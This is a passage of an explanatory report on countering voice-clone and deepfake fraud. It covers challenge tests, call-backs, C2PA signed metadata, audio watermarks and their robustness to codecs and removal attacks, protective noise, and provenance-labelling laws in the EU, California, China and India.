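4. A small detector looks for distortion in that piece alone.

An impersonator who is asked to hum could avoid detection by briefly switching off the cloning software and humming in their own voice, or by ignoring the request. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* therefore also checks that the speaker's identity has stayed the same and that the caller has done the task, and it sets a time limit. The method significantly improved the results of existing detectors against five live voice-cloning tools. In *PITCH* (2024), a company employee requests the challenge when a caller seems suspicious.

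A challenge works best as a second test, because it takes up the caller's time. In the bank example, suppose staff challenge all 10,094 flagged callers, and the challenge exposes 90% of clones and wrongly fails 2% of genuine callers. About 86 clones and 200 genuine callers would fail, so the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.9% to 30%. This assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, but a poor phone line could cause errors in both.

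The evidence is also ageing, since the five tools date from 2023 or earlier. Each challenge depends on a weakness that developers may fix, and a model trained on laughter, whispering and singing would handle many of them. Defenders can add new challenges, but they then have to keep up with new generators, as the makers of ordinary detectors do. A genuine caller who has just been in an accident may also be too hurt or upset to hum.

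### Calling back and family passwords

Calling back on a saved number lets people check a request without relying on clone detection. A fraudster can make a familiar name or number appear on the victim's screen, but a new call to that number normally reaches its real owner, who can say whether they made the request. This check works the same way however good the clone is, however common clones are, and whether or not the generator is known.

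No controlled trial has measured how well call-backs prevent fraud, so the case for them rests on how known frauds worked. At Arup and Fideuram, one outgoing call to the supposed sender would probably have been enough to stop the fraud. Call-backs can still fail if the fraudster has taken over the real person's phone number or diverted its calls, if the victim dials a number the caller supplied, or if the real person can't be reached. A well-prepared fraudster might know, for example, that the person is on a plane.

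Pressure is the more common obstacle. An employee who has just heard the chief executive ask for secrecy may not dare to check. A company can solve this by requiring a call-back for every large transfer or change of bank details, whoever asks, so that the employee doesn't have to accuse a superior of being a fake. Molesini was the chairman, so the rule would also have to apply to the people at the top and let the finance department refuse them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI also urges consumers to pause before they act, with the slogan "Take a Beat".

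Families can also agree on a password to ask for in an emergency. This helps when a relative might really be calling from a borrowed phone, because calling their usual number would then prove nothing. There is little evidence on how well passwords work. Participants in the small study of simulated scam calls favoured a codeword, but the study did not measure how often people remember to ask for one. A useful password cannot be found online, which rules out pets, schools and birthdays. Families also need to practise, because they may well believe a caller who is crying and claims to have forgotten the password.

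## Watermarks, signed metadata and protected recordings

Calling back works because the supposed caller can confirm a request over a line the impersonator doesn't control. Other safeguards must be added to recordings in advance. Cameras and editing programs can sign a file so that others can check its origin, companies that run generators can hide a watermark in their output, and people who publish recordings of their own voice can add noise to spoil any clone made from them. None of these methods requires anyone to recognise the traces of an unfamiliar generator.

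### How a file gets its signature

The best-known standard for signing media files is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose a news photographer's camera supports it:

1. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera records statements about it, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA calls these *assertions*.
2. The camera adds a *hash* of the picture, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel.
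3. The camera lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a *manifest*, which the camera stores in the file.
4. A picture editor later crops the photograph. The editing program writes a new manifest that names the original as an *ingredient*, describes the crop, gives a new hash and carries the program's own signature.

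Trust in the record depends on who signed it, according to C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*. Each signature comes with an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, which identifies the owner of the key. C2PA (2025) chose these certificates because it preferred existing technology to new inventions. Certificates expire, but a trusted time-stamp can show that the file was signed while its certificate was valid, so people can keep checking the file indefinitely.

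C2PA sets out the order in which software checks a file. The software starts with the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the certificate has been revoked. It then checks the assertions, the ingredients and finally the picture itself, which has to match its hash.

A file that passes every check proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file, but the statements may still be false. A photographer can stage a scene or point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake. A fraudster with a valid certificate can sign a cloned voice.

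In cases of impersonation, people mostly want to know whether the person in the recording endorses it. *Identity Assertion*, an extension to the standard, lets a named person add their own signature, separate from the camera's or program's. If a chief executive signed every official video this way, employees who knew about the practice would have a reason to doubt an unsigned one.

A manifest is easy to lose. Websites often make a smaller copy of each upload, and the copy has no manifest unless the website's software transfers it. A screenshot or re-recording also lacks the original's manifest. Viewers then see an unsigned file and can't tell whether it was ever signed.

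### Training a watermark

A watermark is part of the sound or picture, so it can remain after the metadata has gone. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a watermark for synthetic speech from Meta and two French research institutes. It consists of two neural networks, an embedder that adds the mark and a decoder that finds it. They train together on one-second clips of 16,000 samples:

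1. The embedder takes the speech *s* and produces a faint signal *δ* of the same length. The marked speech is *s* + *δ*.
2. The training program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It puts back the unmarked speech in 40% of cases, inserts silence in 20% and another recording in 20%, and leaves the other 20% alone. This teaches the decoder to find where the mark starts and stops.
3. The program applies an edit, such as filtering, noise or a change of speed.
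4. The decoder gives every sample a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of the mark.
5. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors and the audible difference between marked and unmarked speech.

The last step relies on the fact that people don't notice a quiet sound at the same moment and pitch as a louder one. The program penalises the embedder for any part of the mark that is loud compared with the speech around it. Listeners rated AudioSeal's marked clips 77 out of 100 for quality on average, compared with 80 for the originals.

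Google's SynthID marks the output of Google's own generators. For pictures, it uses a similar pair of networks, one to add the mark and one to recognise it.

San Roman and colleagues also compared AudioSeal with an ordinary detector trained to recognise speech from Voicebox, a Meta generator. Both separated Voicebox's output from untouched recordings without error. When the genuine recordings had passed through a vocoder, the detector's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, evidently because it had learned to detect vocoder traces, while AudioSeal still made no errors. A watermark check would therefore be less likely than a detector to wrongly flag genuine callers whose phones process their speech.

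AudioSeal's decoder scores every audio sample, so it can also find short insertions that detectors such as ARCAS miss. Background music also weakens detectors, but it had little effect on AudioSeal. With unmarked music mixed in, AudioSeal detected 98.8% of watermarked speech and falsely flagged 3.1% of unmarked speech.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate with 16 bits

Developers can calculate the false-alarm rate of many watermarks in advance. Suppose a company hides the same 16-bit message, a row of sixteen 0s and 1s, in all its synthetic speech. The decoder extracts sixteen bits from any recording, marked or not, and the company counts how many match its message. In an unmarked recording, each bit should have a 50% chance of matching.

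There are 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely rows of bits. One of them matches the message in all 16 places, 16 match in exactly 15 places and 120 in exactly 14. If the company flags every recording with at least τ matches, the share of genuine recordings it flags is:

[C(16, τ) + C(16, τ+1) + … + C(16, 16)] / 65,536

C(16, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* places out of 16. The last column of this table assumes that compression leaves each bit of a marked recording correct 90% of the time, independently of the others:

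| Matches required | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million genuine recordings | Marked recordings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0015% | 15 | 19% |
| 15 | 0.026% | 259 | 51% |
| 14 | 0.21% | 2,090 | 79% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 10,635 | 93% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 38,406 | 98% |

A longer message makes it easier to catch marked recordings without raising many false alarms. With 32 bits and a threshold of 26 matches, the company would catch 96% of marked recordings with a false-alarm rate of 0.027%. But the embedder would have to hide twice as much information in the same speech, so a smaller share of the bits might survive.

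The calculation holds only if unmarked speech produces random bits. San Roman and colleagues tested this on WavMark, an earlier watermark that hides 32 bits in each second of sound. On 10,000 genuine samples, its raw outputs centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, so it produced too many 0s. If each bit had a 60% chance of being 0 and the company's message were sixteen 0s, a threshold of 14 would flag 1.8% of genuine recordings, nearly nine times the calculated rate.

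AudioSeal avoids the problem by separating detection of the mark from identification of the source. One output indicates whether a mark is present, and an operator can set its threshold by running the decoder on a large set of unmarked recordings. A 16-bit message identifies which version of a generator, or which customer, produced the speech.

With 16-bit messages, customers become harder to tell apart as their number grows. If 10,000 customers have random messages, each message has on average two or three others that differ by one bit, so a single error can point to the wrong customer. In a test with 10,000 possible messages and a range of edits, AudioSeal identified the right message for 56% of recordings. Of the recordings it flagged, it attributed about 12% to the wrong source. This accuracy may be good enough to start an investigation, but not to accuse anyone.

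### What survives compression

San Roman and colleagues tested both watermarks on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips after various edits, with these accuracies:

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% |
| Echo | 100% | 93% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Playback 1.25 times as fast | 99% | 50% |
| Removal of everything above 500 Hz | 99% | 50% |
| Removal of everything below 1,500 Hz | 61% | 100% |
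| EnCodec (neural codec) | 98% | 51% |

AudioSeal puts its mark mainly in the lower frequencies, where speech is strongest, and WavMark uses higher ones. Removing the low frequencies weakens AudioSeal's mark but damages the speech more than removing the high ones, so AudioSeal's weakness is less serious than WavMark's. The figures somewhat overstate how well both would work in practice, because the team chose the best threshold for each edit, while a platform has to use one threshold for everything.

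A phone line's narrow frequency range alone should not erase AudioSeal's watermark. The decoder made no errors on speech limited to 500 to 5,000 Hz, and a phone line carries about 300 to 3,400 Hz. The tests did not cover telephone codecs, or playing the speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Re-recording adds echo, noise and filtering at once, so good results on each separately are only mildly encouraging.

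Neural codecs have since proved a much bigger problem than the 98% in the table suggests. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after four passes through EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, detectors still found AudioSeal's mark in 11.2% of cases and WavMark's in none. The paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, was detected in 89.3% of cases, but its message could be recovered in only 24.6%.

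The difference comes from where the mark is. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that most watermarks alter the waveform or its spectrum. A neural codec's codes keep only what matters to the sound, so the codec can discard a mark designed to be inaudible.

DeltaMark instead puts its watermark in the compressed representation. The mark survived the four passes in 87.0% of cases even in a version not trained against codecs, so the location of the mark seems to matter more than such training. Stronger compression weakens this mark too. At 3 kilobits per second, the decoder found it in 54.6% of cases and recovered the message in 4.1%.

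*NeuMark* (2026) found the same pattern with another design that works inside a codec's representation. AudioSeal and WavMark did very well after ordinary processing but badly after neural codecs, while NeuMark held up better. Speed changes caused problems for every method tested, and one codec with extreme compression badly damaged the marks.

Training a watermark against one codec does not protect it from all the others. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training against either of two efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, helped against several codecs not used in training. But training a watermark against one of the two did not make it robust to the other. Watermark developers therefore have the same difficulty with new codecs that detector developers have with new generators, though they have the advantage of being able to change the watermark as well as the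 decoder.

### Removed and forged marks

Deliberate attempts to remove a watermark can damage it more than accidental processing does. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) tested a range of speech watermarks and found none that withstood every class of alteration. Several kinds of neural processing made the marks much harder to detect while the speech still sounded good.

San Roman and colleagues found that attackers with a copy of AudioSeal's decoder could raise its error by around 80% while keeping the sound quality high. Attackers without the decoder had to degrade the speech considerably and still had a smaller effect. The team therefore recommends that developers publish their training code but keep the decoder's parameters secret, but journalists and courts then have to rely on the developer to check watermarks.

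Forgers can also add a watermark to a genuine recording. A politician caught on tape could then cite the watermark as proof that the recording is synthetic. San Roman and colleagues mention that forgers could also mark so many genuine recordings that false alarms overwhelm the people checking them. They did not test how easily either tactic would work.

AudioSeal's embedder accepts any speech, genuine or synthetic, so anyone who has it can mark a genuine recording without defeating any protection. A company could keep its embedder on its own servers, but it would also have to stop customers from uploading a genuine recording and getting a marked copy back. A digital signature inside the watermark would be a stronger defence, but common signatures take 512 bits or more, and AudioSeal's watermark carries only 16 bits.

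Signed metadata is lost more easily than a watermark but is harder to forge, because forging it requires the signer's key. A publisher can combine the two by storing the metadata in an online database and using a watermark to point to it, so that viewers can find it even after a website has removed it from the file. For this, the watermark also needs to carry more than 16 bits, which can distinguish only 65,536 records.

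### Noise that spoils the clone

People who worry about being cloned can try to make their published recordings useless as reference clips by adding noise that hardly bothers listeners but disrupts a speech generator. Jin and colleagues tested four such methods in RVCBench. Three (POP, SPEC and SafeSpeech) adjust the noise step by step to make a stand-in generator perform as badly as possible, within a limit on the noise's loudness. This helps only if the noise also disrupts the impersonator's generator. The fourth, Enkidu, targets a speaker-recognition model instead.

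The table gives the share of clones that a speaker-verification system accepted as the right person. The last row is the average for the benchmark's 18 main generators:

| Generator | Unprotected | Random noise | POP | SPEC | SPEC, then denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 94% | 16% | 88% | 27% | 72% |
| XTTS-v2 | 91% | 46% | 83% | 47% | 63% |
| MGM-Omni | 93% | 48% | 85% | 34% | 70% |
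| CosyVoice 2 | 97% | 82% | 93% | 64% | 77% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 97% | 85% | 94% | 76% | 83% |
| Average of 18 | 86% | 47% | 71% | 42% | 62% |

SPEC halved the acceptance rate on average, but random noise did nearly as well. The random noise was slightly louder, so the comparison is a little unfair to SPEC. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from giving the generator a bad recording, and only a small part from the design of the noise. SPEC was least effective against Qwen3-TTS, the hardest of the 18 generators for detectors, and three-quarters of that generator's clones were still accepted.

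POP stopped two generators, FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD, almost completely and had little effect on most of the others. A speaker can't choose which generator an impersonator will use, so protection this uneven is hard to rely on.

The noise is also more audible than its designers intended. On an automatic 1-to-5 scale of how natural speech sounds, recordings protected with SPEC, SafeSpeech or Enkidu scored between 1.4 and 1.5, about the same as recordings with random noise. Recordings protected with POP scored 3.0. Few podcasters or teachers would publish recordings that sound as unnatural as those from the first three methods.

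Ordinary denoising software undid almost half of SPEC's effect, raising the average acceptance rate from 42% to 62%. Jin and colleagues still conclude that simple denoising is generally not enough to get around the protection. This has some support, because the clones' measured similarity to the speaker recovered much less. For CosyVoice 2, it was 0.58 without protection, 0.30 with SPEC and 0.34 after denoising. But an impersonator can make many attempts and keep the best, and at a 62% success rate most of them would be accepted.

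A more basic problem is that protection has to cover every recording. Adding noise to a new podcast doesn't protect an old video or a friend's post, and an impersonator can use those instead.

### Generators that leave the mark out

The main objection to watermarks is that they depend on whoever runs the generator. AudioSeal adds its mark after the speech is finished, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out, so a person who runs an open generator can leave that step out. Other watermarks are added during generation, such as the one *MARC* (2026) describes for generators that produce sound piece by piece, but people who control the program can also change how it generates speech. Qwen3-TTS, Voxtral and ZONOS3-Mini are free to download, so a careful impersonator doesn't need a service that marks its output.

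Watermarks are still useful against careless impersonators. In January 2024, someone used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to make a fake recording of President Biden urging American voters to stay away from the polls. A service that marks all its output can confirm within seconds that it generated a suspicious clip, however good the clone is. A missing mark proves very little, because the clip may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

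Defenders of signed metadata reply that it identifies genuine recordings rather than synthetic ones. Forgers can't stop a broadcaster or a camera from signing, and they can't produce the broadcaster's signature, whatever generator they have. The defenders are right about recordings that carry a signature, but most of the difficult cases involve recordings that don't.

How suspicious an unsigned recording should seem depends on how many genuine recordings have signatures. If no fakes have a trusted signature, then:

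odds that an unsigned recording is fake = odds before × (1 ÷ share of genuine recordings without a signature)

If fakes are never signed and 5% of genuine recordings are, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which barely changes them. If 95% of genuine recordings are signed, it multiplies the odds by 20. Signing therefore protects a broadcaster that signs everything long before it helps people judge a clip from an unknown phone.

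Signed metadata is poorly suited to ordinary phone calls. A call has no file in which to store a manifest, and the network may convert the speech to another codec, so a hash of the original sound would no longer match. American phone companies sign callers' numbers under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, but the signature doesn't cover the voice.

A calling app could do better, because it controls the software at both ends. It could sign the sound on the sender's phone and check the signature on the receiver's. But the signature would identify an account or a device, so an impersonator who played a clone into a phone running the app would get a valid signature for that phone. If the clone imitated someone's daughter, the app could warn that the call wasn't coming from her account, though the real daughter could trigger the same warning by calling from a borrowed phone.

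Old footage has no signature from when it was recorded. An archive can sign its collection now, which lets viewers who trust the archive detect later changes to the files. C2PA also supports time-stamp manifests, which prove that a file existed at a given moment. A time-stamp from 2026 can rule out a fake made in 2027, but it can't show that a tape dates from 1995, because someone could easily have cloned the voice by 2026.

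## How widely provenance is used and what the law requires

A mark helps a viewer only if the generator adds it, it stays in the file through editing and reposting, and somebody checks for it. In 2025 and 2026 the largest AI companies adopted marking, but the platforms where people see the content were much slower to check for marks. New laws address both marking and checking, though not equally.

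### Who adds marks

EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the marks and public detectors of several large companies in the summer of 2026:

| Company | Marks in its output | Files its public detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermark, signed metadata | Images, audio, video |
| OpenAI | SynthID watermark, signed metadata | Still images, audio |
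| Meta | Content Seal watermark | Images, audio, video |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut) | Watermark, signed metadata | Images, video |

Each of these detectors works only on its own company's output. Someone with a suspicious clip has to try them one after another, and four negative results don't rule out generators from other companies. The detectors can also miss their own company's output. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's images once they had been cropped, and EBU Spotlight found that Google's missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image.

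Voice-cloning companies have begun to mark their output too. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs as one of Google's partners for SynthID. The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the marking section of a voluntary EU code by 18 November, including Resemble AI, Mistral (which makes Voxtral) and the avatar company Synthesia. ElevenLabs, HeyGen and Alibaba (which makes Qwen3-TTS) are not on the list, but companies can mark their output without signing.

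Some devices sign genuine pictures. Leica sells cameras that do so, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to photographs by default.

### Whether cloning companies check for consent

A consent check could stop a company from making a clone, whereas a mark only identifies the clone afterwards. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed six services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box, or make a similar statement, to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

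The other two services asked for more. Resemble AI required a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which an impersonator could produce by first cloning the voice with a service that had weaker checks. The companies may have tightened their rules since.

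### What platforms do with marked fakes

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw labels on more than 360 million Facebook items during 29 days in October 2024. That figure does not show how many synthetic items had no label. Few people seem to look further, since users interacted with the label on fewer than 6 million items across all of Meta's apps.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has twice posted fakes of known origin to measure what share of them platforms label. For its first audit, released in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their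 own generators.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, from March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the remaining failures occur because companies use different formats. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that Meta AI records a picture's origin in an older kind of metadata. Google and OpenAI use C2PA metadata instead. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

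Platforms can also fail to preserve or disclose provenance information after upload. According to the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post posted one marked AI video on eight platforms. All eight removed the marker, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One video is a very small sample, but the result fits the larger audits.

All of these tests used pictures or video from companies that had promised to cooperate. None covered cloned voices posted as audio. Fakes from generators that add no mark would presumably be identified less often.

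### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts separate legal duties on the companies that supply generators ("providers") and on the organisations and professionals who use them ("deployers"). The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both sets of duties.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text, and give people a way to detect it. The guidelines specifically include realistic speech in a particular person's voice. Deployers who publish a deepfake must also label it visibly or audibly, so a hidden watermark is not enough. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking.

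EBU Spotlight writes that all AI-generated or modified content now needs a label in the EU, which is too broad. The main exceptions and gaps are:

- *Private use.* A person who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons does not have to label it, even on social media. The company behind the generator still has to mark it.
- *Ordinary editing.* Noise reduction, minor cropping and similar changes need no mark. Neither does a customised synthetic voice that only lets a person with a disability speak their own words.
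- *Live content.* A provider may leave out the mark if nobody records the content, marking is not technically feasible and the audience knows that the content is synthetic. A face swap in a fraudulent call fails the last condition.
- *Art and satire.* An evidently artistic or satirical work still needs a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.
- *Platforms.* A website that only distributes other people's content has no duty under Article 50 to look for marks. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve them.

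Article 50 applies to free, open-source generators, but not to a published model or component that isn't a complete AI system. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking. The obligations for a downloadable model like Qwen3-TTS may therefore depend on whether regulators treat it as a system or a component.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

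Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice published on 10 June 2026. IPTC (2026) describes its two main methods, signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and notes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. An earlier draft also required a watermark that anyone could read, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the final version makes this one of several ways to let different companies' tools work together. The guidelines allow a company to rely on its own detector only until a shared standard is ready.

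### California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), as amended in October 2025, covers images, video and audio but not text. Its duties arrive in stages:

| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Generators with over a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark, offer customers a visible one and provide a free detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Check uploads for standard provenance data and show users what they find |
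| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host generators | Not knowingly offer generators that leave out the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and sound recorders | Offer signed provenance data, switched on by default |

The hidden mark is compulsory, but Business and Professions Code section 22757.3 leaves the visible one to the customer, so an impersonator can decline it. Smaller generators are exempt from the duties in the first row, but the rule for hosting sites could still affect them. That rule is the only duty in the European or Californian law aimed at websites where people download generators, and it doesn't cover copies they already have.

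Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*. A generative AI company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford.

Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies that met California's size threshold, including ElevenLabs, HeyGen and Synthesia. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have none. Only one of the other companies' detectors recognised every image from that company's generator. California's rule was already in force, while the EU's deadline for older systems was not until December.

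### China and India

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Generation services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible or audible label to material that could mislead, such as imitated voices and swapped faces. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post if they find the hidden label. If it is missing, they must still label the post as possibly synthetic when the uploader says it is synthetic, or as suspected when they find other traces of AI. A customer who accepts responsibility for labelling can ask for a copy without the visible or audible label, and the service then keeps a record for at least six months.

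India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that create synthetic media must label it prominently, with a spoken notice at the start of audio, and add permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers with technical tools and label synthetic content. Routine editing that doesn't change the meaning is exempt.

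### How much of the problem each law reaches

Suppose that 60% of the fakes people post come from generators that mark their output, that 80% of those marks survive until upload, and that half of all uploads go to platforms that check. If these shares are independent, the platforms label:

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24, or 24% of fakes

The laws act on different factors:

| Factor | EU | California | China | India |
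|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators that mark (60%) | Required | Required above a million users | Required | Required |
| Marks that survive (80%) | Marks must be robust where feasible | Platforms may not knowingly strip marks from 2027 | Ban on malicious removal | Services may not enable removal |
| Platforms that check (50%) | Encouraged | Required from 2027 | Required | Required of large platforms |

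If one factor rises to 100% and the others stay the same, the result is 40% when every generator marks its output, 30% when every mark survives and 48% when every platform checks for marks. With these figures, the largest gain comes from platform checks, which Article 50 does not require. Europe may still benefit from rules elsewhere, because a platform that builds a checking system for California can also use it in Europe.

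The 24% figure may be too high because it is based on platforms labeling 40% of the fakes that start with a mark (0.80 × 0.50), whereas Indicator's first audit found 33%. Some of the files in that audit may have started without a readable mark, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

The average also combines fakes made for fun with fakes made for fraud. People who post AI videos for fun mostly use popular services, but a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 10% of fraudulent fakes came from generators that add a mark, platforms would label 4% of all fraudulent fakes, or 8% if every platform checked. Phone calls have no platform to check for a mark.

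### What a missing mark should mean

A missing AI label is weak evidence that a recording is genuine. If 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and platforms label 24 of the fakes and none of the genuine clips, then 76 of the 976 unlabeled clips are fake. The missing label lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 10% to 7.8%, which is too little to justify trusting the clip.

If platforms labelled 90 of the 100 fakes, the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake would fall to 1.1%, and viewers would have good reason to trust such clips more. But the ten remaining fakes would come mainly from people who had deliberately avoided a label, and those people would benefit most from that trust.

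Viewers may also make the opposite mistake and take a genuine recording for a fake because it is unsigned. A witness who films a violent arrest on an old phone will have an unsigned video. A newer phone may sign the video, but a messaging app can remove the signature when it compresses the file. The witness may also remove it on purpose, since the time and phone model could help someone identify them. An official who wants to deny the event can then point out that the video has no signature. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that wrongdoers gain from the existence of fakes.

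Indicator notes that labels don't solve the problem of people dismissing real images as synthetic, but it gives no count of such cases. People can make this mistake without a missing signature to prompt it, since viewers in the DF26 experiment called about a quarter of the genuine clips fake with no labels to guide them.

A missing signature should be treated as weak evidence of a fake while few genuine recordings carry one. California's 2028 rule will make signatures more common, starting with people who buy new devices. Owners of older phones will then look more suspicious, even though their recordings haven't changed.

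How platforms display provenance can increase or reduce doubt about genuine unsigned recordings. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes LinkedIn's badge for images with verified Content Credentials, which users can open to see which camera or software produced the image. The badge gives users more reason to trust signed images without implying that unsigned ones are fake. A warning on every unsigned recording would do much more harm, because it would cast doubt on most genuine recordings.
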